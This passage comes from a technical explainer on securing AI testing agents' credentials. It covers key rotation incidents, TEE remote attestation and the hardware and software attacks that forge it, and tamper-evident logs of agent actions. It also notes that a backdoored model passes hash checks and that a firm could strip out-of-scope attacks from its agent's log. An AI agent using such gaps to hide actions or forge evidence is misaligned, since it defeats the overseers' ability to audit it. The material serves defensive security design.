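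Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend using a token-signing key for at most 30 days if it serves many of a cloud company's customers. The limit is three months if each customer has a separate key, and a year for a system an organisation runs on its own premises. They recommend automating key replacement, but common software doesn't always make this easy. *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* (Łaskawiec, 2026) compares their draft with Keycloak, an open-source login server. In January, automatic replacement of signing keys still appeared to be a request on the Keycloak developers' to-do list.

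In May 2023, Storm-0558, an espionage group linked to China, began using an old Microsoft key to forge login tokens, which let it read US officials' email. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts and had planned to retire it in March 2021. But staff had to replace consumer keys by hand, and after a major outage linked to that process in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing them at all. It also had no system to alert staff that a key was too old.

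The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft's email service also accepted it for organisations because the software did not properly distinguish between the two sets of keys. In effect, it verified the signature without checking whether the signer had authority over the account. Storm-0558 got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

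The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June, with the help of a log that Microsoft sold only as part of a premium service. It told Microsoft the next day, and Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June. Storm-0558 switched to phishing almost immediately, as the cheapest-route rule predicts, and this is good evidence that the revocation worked.

Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft but still did not know how it happened when the board finished its review. In September 2023 it had blamed a file left behind by a software crash. It later found no crash file containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. Without knowing how the key leaked, nobody can be sure that an HSM would have prevented the theft. The case for rotation is stronger. Microsoft suspects, without direct evidence, a connection to a break-in in 2021. If the group stole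 the key then, a 30-day limit would have made it useless long before 2023.

The board also recommends that cloud companies record each token they issue and check later requests against the record. A token forged with a stolen key would then fail despite its valid signature, because it would have no entry. The client in the running case could do the same by letting the provider look up each grant's number. This would stop a thief who had only the key, but probably not an intruder who controlled the issuing server, because the intruder could also add a false entry.

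### Revoking tokens after a theft

Many services accept a token after checking its signature and expiry date, without contacting the issuer. This is fast and works even when the issuer is offline, but the service may keep accepting a token that the issuer has revoked. Galluzzo and Regenscheid accept that immediate revocation everywhere is not always possible. They generally recommend tokens that last no more than an hour, and require issuers to stop renewing them after a suspected compromise, so that a thief can use a stolen token for at most another hour.

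A model provider can do better because it handles every exploit request itself and can check each time whether the grant has been revoked. It still needs a rule for when it can't reach the client's revocation service. If it accepts requests then, a thief can keep using a revoked grant by taking that service offline. Refusing them lets the same attack interrupt honest testers, but it is safer for exploits because delaying a test usually does less harm than giving a thief an exploit.

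Revocation can't start until someone notices the theft, and slow detection caused most of the delay in revoking the tokens stolen from Drift in 2025. Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites and connect to their customer databases. The Record's *Salesloft hacker broke into GitHub* reports that an intruder had access to the GitHub account of Drift's owner, Salesloft, from March to June. The intruder also got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that connected the chatbot to customers' other systems.

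The thieves used these tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export data from Salesforce, which hosts such databases (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, 2025). They didn't need a flaw in Salesforce, because the tokens were genuine. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known use. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have lost data (The Hacker News, *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025).

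The thieves then searched the exported data for passwords and cloud keys. Revoking Drift's tokens did not cancel these credentials, so each customer had to find and replace them. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift in its 20 August notice but didn't mention the token theft. Customers therefore had little reason to search their data. By 28 August, Google was advising them to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

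An attacker who breaks into a company that holds tokens for hundreds of customers can steal from all of them. Proof of possession would have helped only if Drift had kept the matching private keys somewhere the intruder couldn't copy them from, such as an HSM.

### Recovering a lost key and sharing control

People lose keys, so every system needs a way to replace them, and an attacker can pretend to have lost one. If a support agent will reset an account for anyone who knows the owner's birthday, the owner's hardware key adds little protection. OpenAI's Advanced Account Security therefore turns off recovery by email and text message, and OpenAI's support staff can't restore access. Users have to rely on backup passkeys, spare security keys or recovery keys, and they can lose the account if they lose all of these.

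An issuer faces a similar problem on a larger scale. If the client loses its signing key, the provider should verify the client's identity at least as carefully as it did the first time before accepting a new key. Backups make such a loss less likely, but someone can steal them. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend encrypting backups with another key that stays in tamper-evident hardware.

Threshold signing guards against loss and theft of keys. The client could give three managers a key each and have the provider accept any grant that two of them sign. Some schemes instead split a single private key into three shares, any two of which can produce an ordinary signature without reassembling the key. Either way, the client can still issue grants after losing one key or share, and a thief who steals only one can't issue any.

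Suppose each of the three keys has a 5% chance of compromise in a given year, independently of the others. An attacker needs at least two, and the probability of getting them is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

This is about a seventh of the risk with a single key. Requiring all three signatures would lower the risk to about 0.01%, but losing any one key would then stop the client from issuing grants.

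The keys are rarely independent in practice. The managers may use the same signing software, or one administrator may look after all three devices. Suppose 2 percentage points of each key's 5% risk come from a shared flaw that exposes all three keys at once. The chance that an attacker gets at least two is then about 2.3%, roughly three times the chance if the keys were independent. Using different software and different administrators helps more than adding another key with the same weakness. The managers also have to check each grant separately, since two signatures offer little protection if the second manager always trusts the first.

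### When the signature algorithm is weak

A flaw in the signature algorithm can let an attacker forge signatures without a private key or a device that holds one. Replacing a key with another of the same type doesn't help, because the new key uses the same algorithm.

AI models have begun to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant signatures. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halves a key's strength, so a key designed to withstand 2^128 steps of work would withstand only 2^64, which a well-funded attacker could manage. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026),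 HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no credentials needed replacing.

Older RSA keys are a more practical concern, because some remain in use. RSA's security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number into primes. According to a PostQuantum.com headline, someone has used Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026) reports that AI agents guided by human experts found both weaknesses within weeks. One lets an attacker bypass older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk. US government rules have barred federal agencies from signing with 1024-bit RSA keys since the end of 2013, and verifiers should no longer accept them.

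| Signature scheme | Status | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Withdrawn candidate, never deployed | Attack found in 2026 |
| 1024-bit RSA | Legacy | Factoring and weak older protections |
| RSA with 2048 bits or more; standard elliptic curves | Normal use | A large quantum computer |
| ML-DSA | US standard since 2024, early adoption | Large signatures, limited software support |

The HAWK and 1024-bit RSA findings don't show how to forge these signatures in normal use. NIST has long estimated that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key takes about 2^32 (four billion) times as much work as breaking a 1024-bit key. Such estimates assume the best attacks known at the time, so they deserve less confidence now that AI is finding new ones.

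Quantum computers are the main reason to replace the schemes in normal use. A large enough machine, which nobody is known to have built, could calculate an RSA or elliptic-curve private key from the public key. Replacement is less urgent for signed permissions than for encrypted messages, because an attacker can record a message today and decrypt it once such a machine exists, but gains nothing by forging a 72-hour grant that has already expired. The signing keys most urgent to replace are those that verifiers will trust for many years, especially trust anchors built into hardware that is difficult to update.

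Standards for the replacement are starting to appear. Musings on Digital Identity, a blog by one of the people who write them, reported in May 2026 that a specification for using ML-DSA in signed tokens had been finished. ML-DSA's larger signatures may require changes to existing designs. Its smallest version has a 2,420-byte signature and a 1,312-byte public key, compared with 64 and 32 bytes for Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve scheme. Each step in a delegation chain like Prakash's would grow from about 360 bytes to 4,000, so a chain of five steps would take 20,000 bytes. Many web servers reject request headers above about 8,000 bytes by default.

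During the change, many verifiers will accept either an old or a new signature so that existing credentials keep working. A forger can then attack whichever scheme is weaker, so the new one adds no protection until the verifier stops accepting the old one on its own. A cautious provider could require both signatures on every grant. A forger would then have to break both schemes, which would protect the provider if ML-DSA turned out to have a flaw like HAWK's.

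## Hardware proof of which software is running

The firm's signature on the grant is the provider's only evidence that a certain public key belongs to the firm's testing agent. An employee could load the matching private key into a modified program that sends a copy of every exploit to a private address, and the provider would see only valid signatures. Remote attestation gives the provider hardware-signed evidence of which program holds the private key.

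### From a nonce to a permission

RFC 9334, a 2023 document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, names the parties to an attestation. The attester is the machine whose software is being checked. The verifier checks the machine's evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. An endorser, normally the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the hardware's signing key, and a reference value provider lists the software that should pass. In the running example, the agent's server is the attester and the model provider is the relying party. The provider can check the evidence itself or hire a service to do it.

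Suppose the agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE big enough for a whole operating system. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both are meant to keep out even the hypervisor, the software that runs many customers' virtual machines on one cloud server. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe how TDX produces its evidence. The provider and the agent could use it as follows:

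1. When the virtual machine starts, Intel's TDX software hashes the system image it loads. This hash is the measurement.
2. The agent creates its key pair inside the virtual machine and never exports the private key.
3. The provider sends a nonce.
4. The agent asks the processor for a report and supplies a hash of the nonce and its public key to go in it.
5. The processor adds a keyed hash to the report, which contains the measurement and the agent's value. A separate Intel program checks the report and signs it.
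6. The provider follows a chain of certificates from that signature to Intel's root key, checks the nonce and public key, and compares the measurement with its reference values.
7. If everything matches, the provider issues a short-lived credential for that public key.

The nonce stops an attacker from replaying an old report. The public key links the program to the key that signs the exploit requests. Without it, the report would show only that some machine was running the right program. In the last step, the provider could also release a secret, such as the key to encrypted model weights, by encrypting it so that only the agent's private key can decrypt it.

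### The GPU's own report

The agent might also run a model on a GPU, perhaps to keep the client's data away from outside services. The processor's measurement doesn't cover the GPU, so NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs sign a separate report about their own firmware and settings. NVIDIA runs services that supply reference values to compare these reports against and check whether a GPU's certificate is still valid. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks the processor's and the GPU's evidence together.

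The GPU needs a confidential virtual machine on the processor to provide this protection, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains. The two exchange keys and encrypt the data that passes between them. Software in the virtual machine controls which GPU gets the work, so a genuine GPU report is worth little if an attacker has replaced that software. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore include the GPU's report in the data that the processor signs.

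### Where reference values come from

A measurement is a hash, so the provider needs to know which program it belongs to. The safest way to find out is to inspect the source code, build the program and hash the result. This works only if the same source always produces an identical file, which many build systems don't guarantee. Otherwise the provider has to rely on a signed statement from whoever built the program. In-toto is a common format for such statements, and Sigstore is a public service for signing them. Model signing applies the same idea to weights, with the publisher signing hashes of the model's files.

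Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose extending these records to training. A developer would sign statements about the data, code, settings and hardware behind a model, each tied to a hash of the finished weights. Before anyone could use the model in a trusted system, a gate would check the statements and allow, quarantine or block the model. If a team downloaded weights from a public site, in a file format that can run code when opened and with no named signer, the gate would quarantine the file until somebody repackaged it or supplied the missing evidence. Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the gate. Even if it works, a developer can still sign a false account of the training data.

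Reference values can also cover less than a customer expects. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives two examples. Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines, but not its source code, so customers can recognise the file but can't easily tell what it does. On Microsoft's cloud, the TDX measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's operating system, and customers have to trust that layer to measure the rest.

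### What a matching measurement shows

If the hardware works as designed, a match shows that a genuine processor loaded exactly the expected software, but not that the software is safe. The software may have undiscovered flaws or receive hostile input, and the model may contain a backdoor that makes it misbehave when its input contains a rare trigger. A backdoored model's weights still have a stable hash, and Tan and colleagues accept that scanning the files cannot reliably detect the backdoor.

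Chantasantitam and colleagues try to attest to something more informative than a hash. In their system, a confidential virtual machine carries out an operation on a model, such as fine-tuning or a benchmark test, and hashes all the inputs and outputs. The processor then signs these hashes together with the name of the operation. A verifier can link several of these proofs, for instance to confirm that an answer came from the model that earned a certain test score. The firm could use this to show that its agent runs the model an outside evaluator tested, without handing over the weights. A good score still wouldn't rule out a backdoor that the test never triggered.

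Training data made this harder to build. Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so the software reads records from an ordinary disk in random order, and an attacker could change a record between two readings. The virtual machine therefore has to hash each record as it uses it. An ordinary running hash would depend on the order, so they multiply the hashes together instead:

MSH = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*)

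Here *d*ᵢ is the record at position *i*, and the multiplication is done in a large finite field, which keeps the result at a fixed size. Because the product is the same in any order, the formula includes each record's position, so an attacker who swaps two records changes the result.

They tested the system on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU and report an overhead below 11% for common operations. When a dataset fitted in protected memory, computing statistics on it took 339 minutes with or without the extra measurements. With the dataset on disk, the measurements raised the time from 332 to 577 minutes, an increase of 74%. They report this as 42.5% because they divide the extra time by the new total. Producing the signed evidence took about a second in either case, so nearly all the extra time came from hashing records one at a time.

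Those comparisons leave out the performance overhead of the TEE itself. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured it in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* by running the same server, with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, with its protections on and off.

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Running a model, well-configured software | About 1–3% |
| Running a model, unmodified software | 30–40% |
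| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Much of the avoidable slowdown comes from sending the GPU one command at a time, because encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. Sending the commands as a single batch reduced that factor to 1.04. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, did not measure how long attestation takes. Still, for a firm that tunes its software, speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid confidential computing.

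### Forging the evidence

A much stronger objection is that attackers can steal the keys that sign the evidence. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail worked on servers with the newer DDR5. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) added another interposer attack. XCA's *Mior* and *SKYFALL* (both 2026) describe two attacks that need only software. The table includes SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects a single program.

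| Attack | What the attacker needs | Products affected | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical access, under $1,000 of equipment | Intel SGX with DDR4 | A key that signs false reports |
| Battering RAM | Physical access, a module costing under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Physical access, control of the operating system, under $1,000 of equipment | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Intel signing keys, secrets from AMD virtual machines |
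| DDRop | Physical access, control of the server, a cheap interposer | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Control over stale memory, false TDX reports |
| Mior | Control of the hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory, false reports |
| Skyfall | Privileged software on the server | AMD SEV-SNP | Data from protected virtual machines |

The 2025 attacks exploit the same weakness. When server TEEs encrypt memory, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so someone who watches the memory traffic can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Intel's first version of SGX used stronger encryption, but it protected far less memory, and that method would slow a large server considerably.

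In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recovered an Intel key from a machine with Intel's top rating, "UpToDate", by observing a single signing operation. With the key, they could sign any report on any computer, even one without a TEE, and Intel's standard checks accepted a report full of nonsense measurements. They spent less than $1,000 on equipment, excluding the server, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. An earlier study had put the equipment cost at about $170,000.

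That price matters most when the attacker owns the machine. If the testing firm keeps its server in its own office, a dishonest owner can take as long as needed to attach the equipment, so attestation raises the cost of forgery by little more than $1,000 and the price of a suitable server. The owner can then use the stolen key to sign any number of false reports until somebody revokes it. The same attack is far harder in a guarded data centre. According to the forum post, it takes about 15 minutes, but the attacker would first have to get past the guards or bribe an employee, then tamper with a running server unnoticed.

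Chuang and colleagues also produced a false NVIDIA attestation without breaking into a GPU. NVIDIA's report didn't identify the virtual machine using the GPU, so they presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own. They didn't own a GPU, according to their website, which Goodin (2025) quotes in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. They combined the borrowed report with a forged TDX report and ran two applications, including a front end for a language model, with no protection. A user who checked both reports would have believed that the conversation was private.

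The manufacturers offered no fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, along with protections such as TDX, reduce the risk. Physical controls do help, but the TEE.fail attack had just defeated TDX.

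HD Moore, who runs the security company RunZero, objected, telling Goodin that protection against physical access is "the entire point" of these products. That is true for a customer who wants to run software safely on a stranger's machine. A TEE that doesn't protect against physical attacks is more useful to a customer who trusts the cloud company's guards and worries mainly about hackers or a rogue administrator taking over the server's software.

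### New attacks in 2026

DDRop uses an interposer that silently discards some of the data on its way to memory, so the processor later reads an older value, which still decrypts correctly. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to switch a TDX virtual machine into debug mode and forge its attestation reports. DDRop makes a repair harder because encryption that hid repeated values would stop an observer from recognising them, but the processor would also need a way to detect old data. The interposer works at full memory speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes.

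The software attacks are a bigger problem for customers who rely on the data centre's guards, because they don't require physical access. In the Mior attack, a malicious hypervisor redirects the memory traffic of AMD's security processor to a device the attacker controls. The start-up checks pass even though the server never set up some crucial memory protections. The hypervisor can then read and alter protected virtual machines or forge valid attestation reports. An administrator could do this, as could an intruder who had taken over the hypervisor.

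Skyfall recovers data that a protected virtual machine leaves behind in the processor's cache, and AMD has assigned it a public vulnerability number. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software-only attack, which extracts a secret seed from AMD's Milan generation of server processors. The chip derives its attestation keys from this seed and the firmware version, so an attacker with the seed should be able to imitate a fully updated chip. A verifier could then not tell from the reported firmware version whether the machine is safe.

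Manufacturers can often fix software flaws with new firmware, and a careful provider will reject machines that haven't installed it. But this doesn't protect the provider if an attacker has already taken a chip's attestation key. The manufacturer then has to revoke that chip's certificate, and it's possible that nobody knows which chips are affected.

### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

An attacker may be able to use a genuine report instead of forging one. In a relay attack, a thief's computer poses as the agent's server and forwards the provider's nonce to the real server. The real server returns a genuine report with the correct signature, nonce and measurement, and the thief passes it on. If the report also contains the agent's public key, the thief still cannot sign an exploit request, because that requires the private key inside the TEE. The borrowed GPU report had no comparable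 link to the virtual machine that presented it.

Attested TLS adds attestation to a TLS connection so that a user can tell whether it ends inside an approved TEE. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented relay attacks, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

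Attestation identifies the software but not the particular machine running it. If a cloud company runs the same approved program on two servers, an attacker who controls the network could divert a connection from one to the other, and the user would still receive a report with the expected measurement. This is harmless if both servers are well guarded, but dangerous if the second is in the attacker's basement with an interposer attached. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that users cannot tell the difference: "We don't know where the hardware is."

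### Endorsing machines and the buildings that hold them

An organisation can help by signing a list of the machines it guards. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, describes a way to do this with the unique ID that manufacturers give each processor:

1. The organisation collects a machine's attestation evidence and checks the manufacturer's signature.
2. It extracts the chip's ID and signs a certificate for it.
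3. A verifier later carries out the normal attestation with that machine.
4. The verifier then checks that the chip ID in the evidence matches one of the organisation's certificates.

An attestation report from a machine in the attacker's basement fails because the chip ID is different. It fails even if the attacker has extracted the machine's signing key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the machine's ID. The organisation can also cancel a certificate immediately when it sells a machine or suspects tampering, without waiting for the manufacturer. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines.

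Several alternatives use the same idea. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign for its machines, but they work only for Intel machines. AMD can issue attestation keys that identify a cloud company, though apparently not other kinds of organisation. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of blockchain projects, has people inspect machines in person and records the results in a shared registry, where a majority of members must approve each addition. This is slow and expensive, but it prevents a company from approving its own machines alone.

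Sakurai assumes that attackers can't physically reach the endorsed machines. A technician who attaches an interposer to one of them for 15 minutes can steal a key with an approved chip ID, then use it to forge reports from anywhere until the organisation notices. The certificate doesn't help against Mior either, because the malicious hypervisor runs on a machine the organisation owns. Goodin also says a government could order a cloud company to attack its own customers' TEEs.

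If the testing firm itself signs the certificates for servers in its office, the provider has to take the firm's word, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary. A large cloud company is a better endorser because it has guards, cameras and little to gain from helping one customer cheat. But when the Ritual employee wrote the forum post, Google did not sign any statement tying its standard TDX and SEV-SNP machines to its own buildings. The employee could have run Google's published firmware in a basement and obtained TDX evidence that looked the same. Microsoft and Amazon provided such statements, and Google was reportedly working on one.

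Blockchain networks had relied on attestation alone more than most other users of the technology, since some let anyone with a valid report join. After WireTap, Secret Network suspended new nodes and accepted only those on an approved list. According to the forum post, every network that responded publicly to the attacks either already screened its operators or began to do so. Attestation is still useful in such a network, because an approved operator's server can run the wrong software by mistake or after a break-in. But admission again depends on an applicant's identity and reputation, so an attacker could still get in through a sham company.

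### Signed licences for AI chips

Some proposals for governing AI would apply the same tools to computing power. A chip would run at full speed only while it held a valid signed licence, which would give the chip's ID and set an expiry date or a maximum amount of computation. The chip would check the signature with a public key built into its hardware. A licence copied to another chip would fail because the ID wouldn't match, and a smuggled chip would slow down once its licence ran out.

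Here the chip is the verifier, and its owner, who has the strongest motive to defeat it, also has physical possession of it. The owner can open the chip, tamper with its clock or try to make it skip the check, without having to get past guards. A state could justify spending millions of dollars to break a single chip if the same method then worked on thousands of others. Anyone who stole the key that signs licences could unlock every chip that accepts it, so the licensing authority would need at least the protections that a credential issuer needs. A licence limits only how much a chip computes, so its holder could use the same allowance to train a medical model or one that writes exploits.

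## Operational records and whether a long history can be faked

Attestation can show which program holds a key, but not what the program did with it. Suppose the client finds, a week after the security test, that somebody also attacked a server outside the agreed range. The firm hands over its agent's log, which doesn't mention that server. A log is an ordinary file, so the firm may have deleted an entry about it before handing the log over. An operational record is a signed log of an agent's permissions and actions, built so that outsiders can detect such changes.

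### Linking entries with hashes

The simplest protection is a hash chain. The hash of each entry *r*ᵢ also covers the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

If the firm edits entry 40, *h*₄₀ changes and so does every later hash. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses such a chain in a gateway that approves or refuses agents' tool calls. A checking program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break. But the firm can also recompute the chain and present the new version as the original. As Kodathala acknowledges, outsiders can detect a complete rewrite only by comparing it with an earlier hash stored beyond the operator's reach. Storing a hash this way is called anchoring.

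*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) considers a similar problem, in which a company that dates documents for its customers might falsify a date for one of them. In the paper's scheme, each certificate includes details of the previous one, and the company tells each customer who the next customer was. To backdate a document, the company would have to fit it into a chain whose later certificates other customers already hold. The company could still invent an entire chain, long enough that anyone trying to follow it would give up.

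They also proposed a scheme that needs no company. The document's hash selects *k* customers, who each sign it with the date. If 10% of customers would sign a false date and *k* is 20, a forger would have to try about 10^20 documents to find one whose hash selects only such customers.

A timestamp shows that a document existed by a certain moment, but its owner may have written it years earlier. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) explains that to show a document is no older than a given moment, the writer has to include something nobody could have predicted before then. For example, the writer could include that day's winning lottery numbers.

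Timestamps also keep old signatures useful after a key theft. If the firm timestamps a grant together with its signature in January, and a thief steals the signing key in March, the thief can't have made the January signature.

### Checking one entry among a million

Checking an old entry in a hash chain can mean recomputing every hash after it. Bayer and colleagues shortened the work with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. For eight entries with hashes *a*₁ to *a*₈, the first four combine into

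*R*₄ = H(H(*a*₁, *a*₂), H(*a*₃, *a*₄))

The other four combine into *c* in the same way, and the root of the whole tree is *R*₈ = H(*R*₄, *c*). To prove that entry 3 is in the tree, the operator sends an inclusion proof consisting of *a*₄, H(*a*₁, *a*₂) and *c*. The reader hashes the entry, combines the hash with these three values in order, and compares the result with *R*₈.

Proving that an entry is in a tree of *N* entries takes about log₂ *N* hashes. For a million entries, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. Everyone whose entry is in the tree can share one published root. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing a daily root in a newspaper, because nobody could alter the copies in every library.

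A log keeps growing, so readers also need to know that today's tree still contains yesterday's entries. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) solved this with what is now called a consistency proof. Suppose a reader saved the root *R*₄ when the log had four entries. When the log has eight, the operator sends *c*, the hash covering the four new entries, and the reader checks that H(*R*₄, *c*) equals the new root. If the operator had changed any of the first four entries, the saved *R*₄ would no longer produce that root.

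Crosby and Wallach could use 3 KB of data to prove that a log of 80 million events contained a particular event. A hash chain might have needed 800 MB for the same proof.

### Stopping a log from having two versions

A dishonest operator can keep two trees, each consistent with its own past. The firm could show the provider a log that includes an attack and show the client one that doesn't. Neither the provider nor the client can detect this alone, so Crosby and Wallach require auditors to compare the roots they have received.

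Witnesses make this comparison routine. A witness stores the last root it signed for a log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines a format for these signatures. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

If there are *M* witnesses and readers require *N* signatures, two conflicting roots can both pass only if at least 2*N* − *M* witnesses signed both. With five witnesses and four required signatures, the operator would have to corrupt three witnesses. If only three signatures were required, corrupting one witness would be enough. The calculation assumes the client and the provider rely on the same five witnesses. If they use separate groups, the operator can show each group a different log without corrupting anyone.

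Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* stresses that witnesses do not examine what the entries say. Other people have to do that.

### From website certificates to AI agents

The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that identify websites. A certificate authority submits each certificate to public logs, which return signed timestamps. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. Nordberg (2014) writes in *Auditable logs?* that the system uses the trees Crosby and Wallach described. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda explains that readers of newer logs check the inclusion proof itself instead of relying on a signed timestamp, and have stronger protection against conflicting versions of the log.

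A similar log could help a client whose signing key has been stolen. If the provider accepted only logged grants, the client could search the log for grants it never issued. Each entry could contain just the client's name and a hash of the grant, so the log would not have to reveal which servers the client was testing.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is extending the idea to signed statements of any kind in a project called SCITT. It published two core documents in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that checks the signature on a statement, adds the statement to a log and returns a receipt. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines a standard format for the receipt, which contains an inclusion or consistency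 proof and the service's signature.

The rest of SCITT is less settled. In late November, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page showed that the document on programming interfaces was with the editors. Another receipt format was due for a decision on 17 December. The page also listed 39 related documents. More than a dozen of them concern AI agents, covering their actions, refusals, approvals and reasoning, and several overlap. Most are proposals that anyone may submit, so a vendor's statement that its agent log "follows an IETF draft" is weak evidence of the log's quality.

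### Four claims about a record

People who cite a tamper-evident log often want it to support more than it can.

| Claim | Does the log prove it? | What the firm could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The entry existed by a certain time | Yes, once anchored | Write it much earlier |
| Nobody has altered it since | Yes, once anchored | Alter it before anchoring |
| It is true | No | Log a scan of one server while attacking another |
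| Nothing is missing | No | Attack a server without logging it |

Birkholz and colleagues accept both negative answers. Registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it, and issuers can choose which statements to submit. They therefore advise readers to reject any statement that lacks a receipt from a service they trust. This works well for grants, because a grant has no effect until a provider accepts it, but not for attacks on a server, which can work without being logged.

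Numbering the entries doesn't reveal omitted actions, because an agent that leaves out an action also doesn't give it a number. In Racioppi's design, the proxy writes the log instead of the agent, so the log should include every call that goes through the proxy. It would miss any other calls, and the reader would have to trust whoever runs the proxy.

### Receipts from the other party

The provider can supply evidence that the firm doesn't control. Each time it delivers an exploit, it could sign a receipt containing a running number, the time, and hashes of the request and the answer. The firm can't forge these receipts. If the provider's numbers run to 14 and the firm's log contains 13 exploits, the client knows that one is missing.

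A receipt is evidence only of what its signer observed. The provider knows that it delivered an exploit for 203.0.113.20, but not where the agent used it. The client's own servers could record incoming attacks, but someone else's server would not report to the client. Two parties can also agree to lie, as when a sham client signs whatever its sham testing firm wants.

Outsiders can rely on the receipts only if they carry public-key signatures. Kodathala's gateway issues receipts as QR codes, and on average 94% of them remained verifiable across eight kinds of handling, including screenshots and cropping. But these receipts use a keyed hash, so, as with macaroons, anyone able to check a receipt can also forge one. The gateway's operator could therefore have forged any receipt it shows to a court.

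### When a thief invents a delegation

The other party's signature matters especially when one organisation's agent passes work to another's. Suppose the testing firm sometimes hires a subcontractor, and someone steals the subcontractor's signing key. The thief carries out an attack and creates a false record that the firm's agent ordered it.

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) compares three formats for such records. In a signed list, the subcontractor's record includes the subcontractor's signature and a hash of the firm's record. A Merkle chain replaces that hash with a root covering all the earlier records. In a co-signed graph, both companies sign a statement containing every field of the subcontractor's record and the hash of the firm's record, so neither signature can be moved to another job.

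| Stolen key | What the thief attempts | Signed list or Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcontractor's | Claim that the firm ordered new work | Accepts | Rejects |
| Subcontractor's | Rewrite a run of the subcontractor's own records | Accepts | Accepts |
| Firm's | Change a record that the subcontractor has already cited | Rejects | Rejects |
| Both | Invent a delegation | Accepts | Accepts |

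Neither the signed list nor the Merkle chain protects against the false order, because the thief can compute the required hash from the firm's record and sign with the stolen key, without the firm's agreement. The Merkle chain uses more elaborate hashing than the list but adds no signature.

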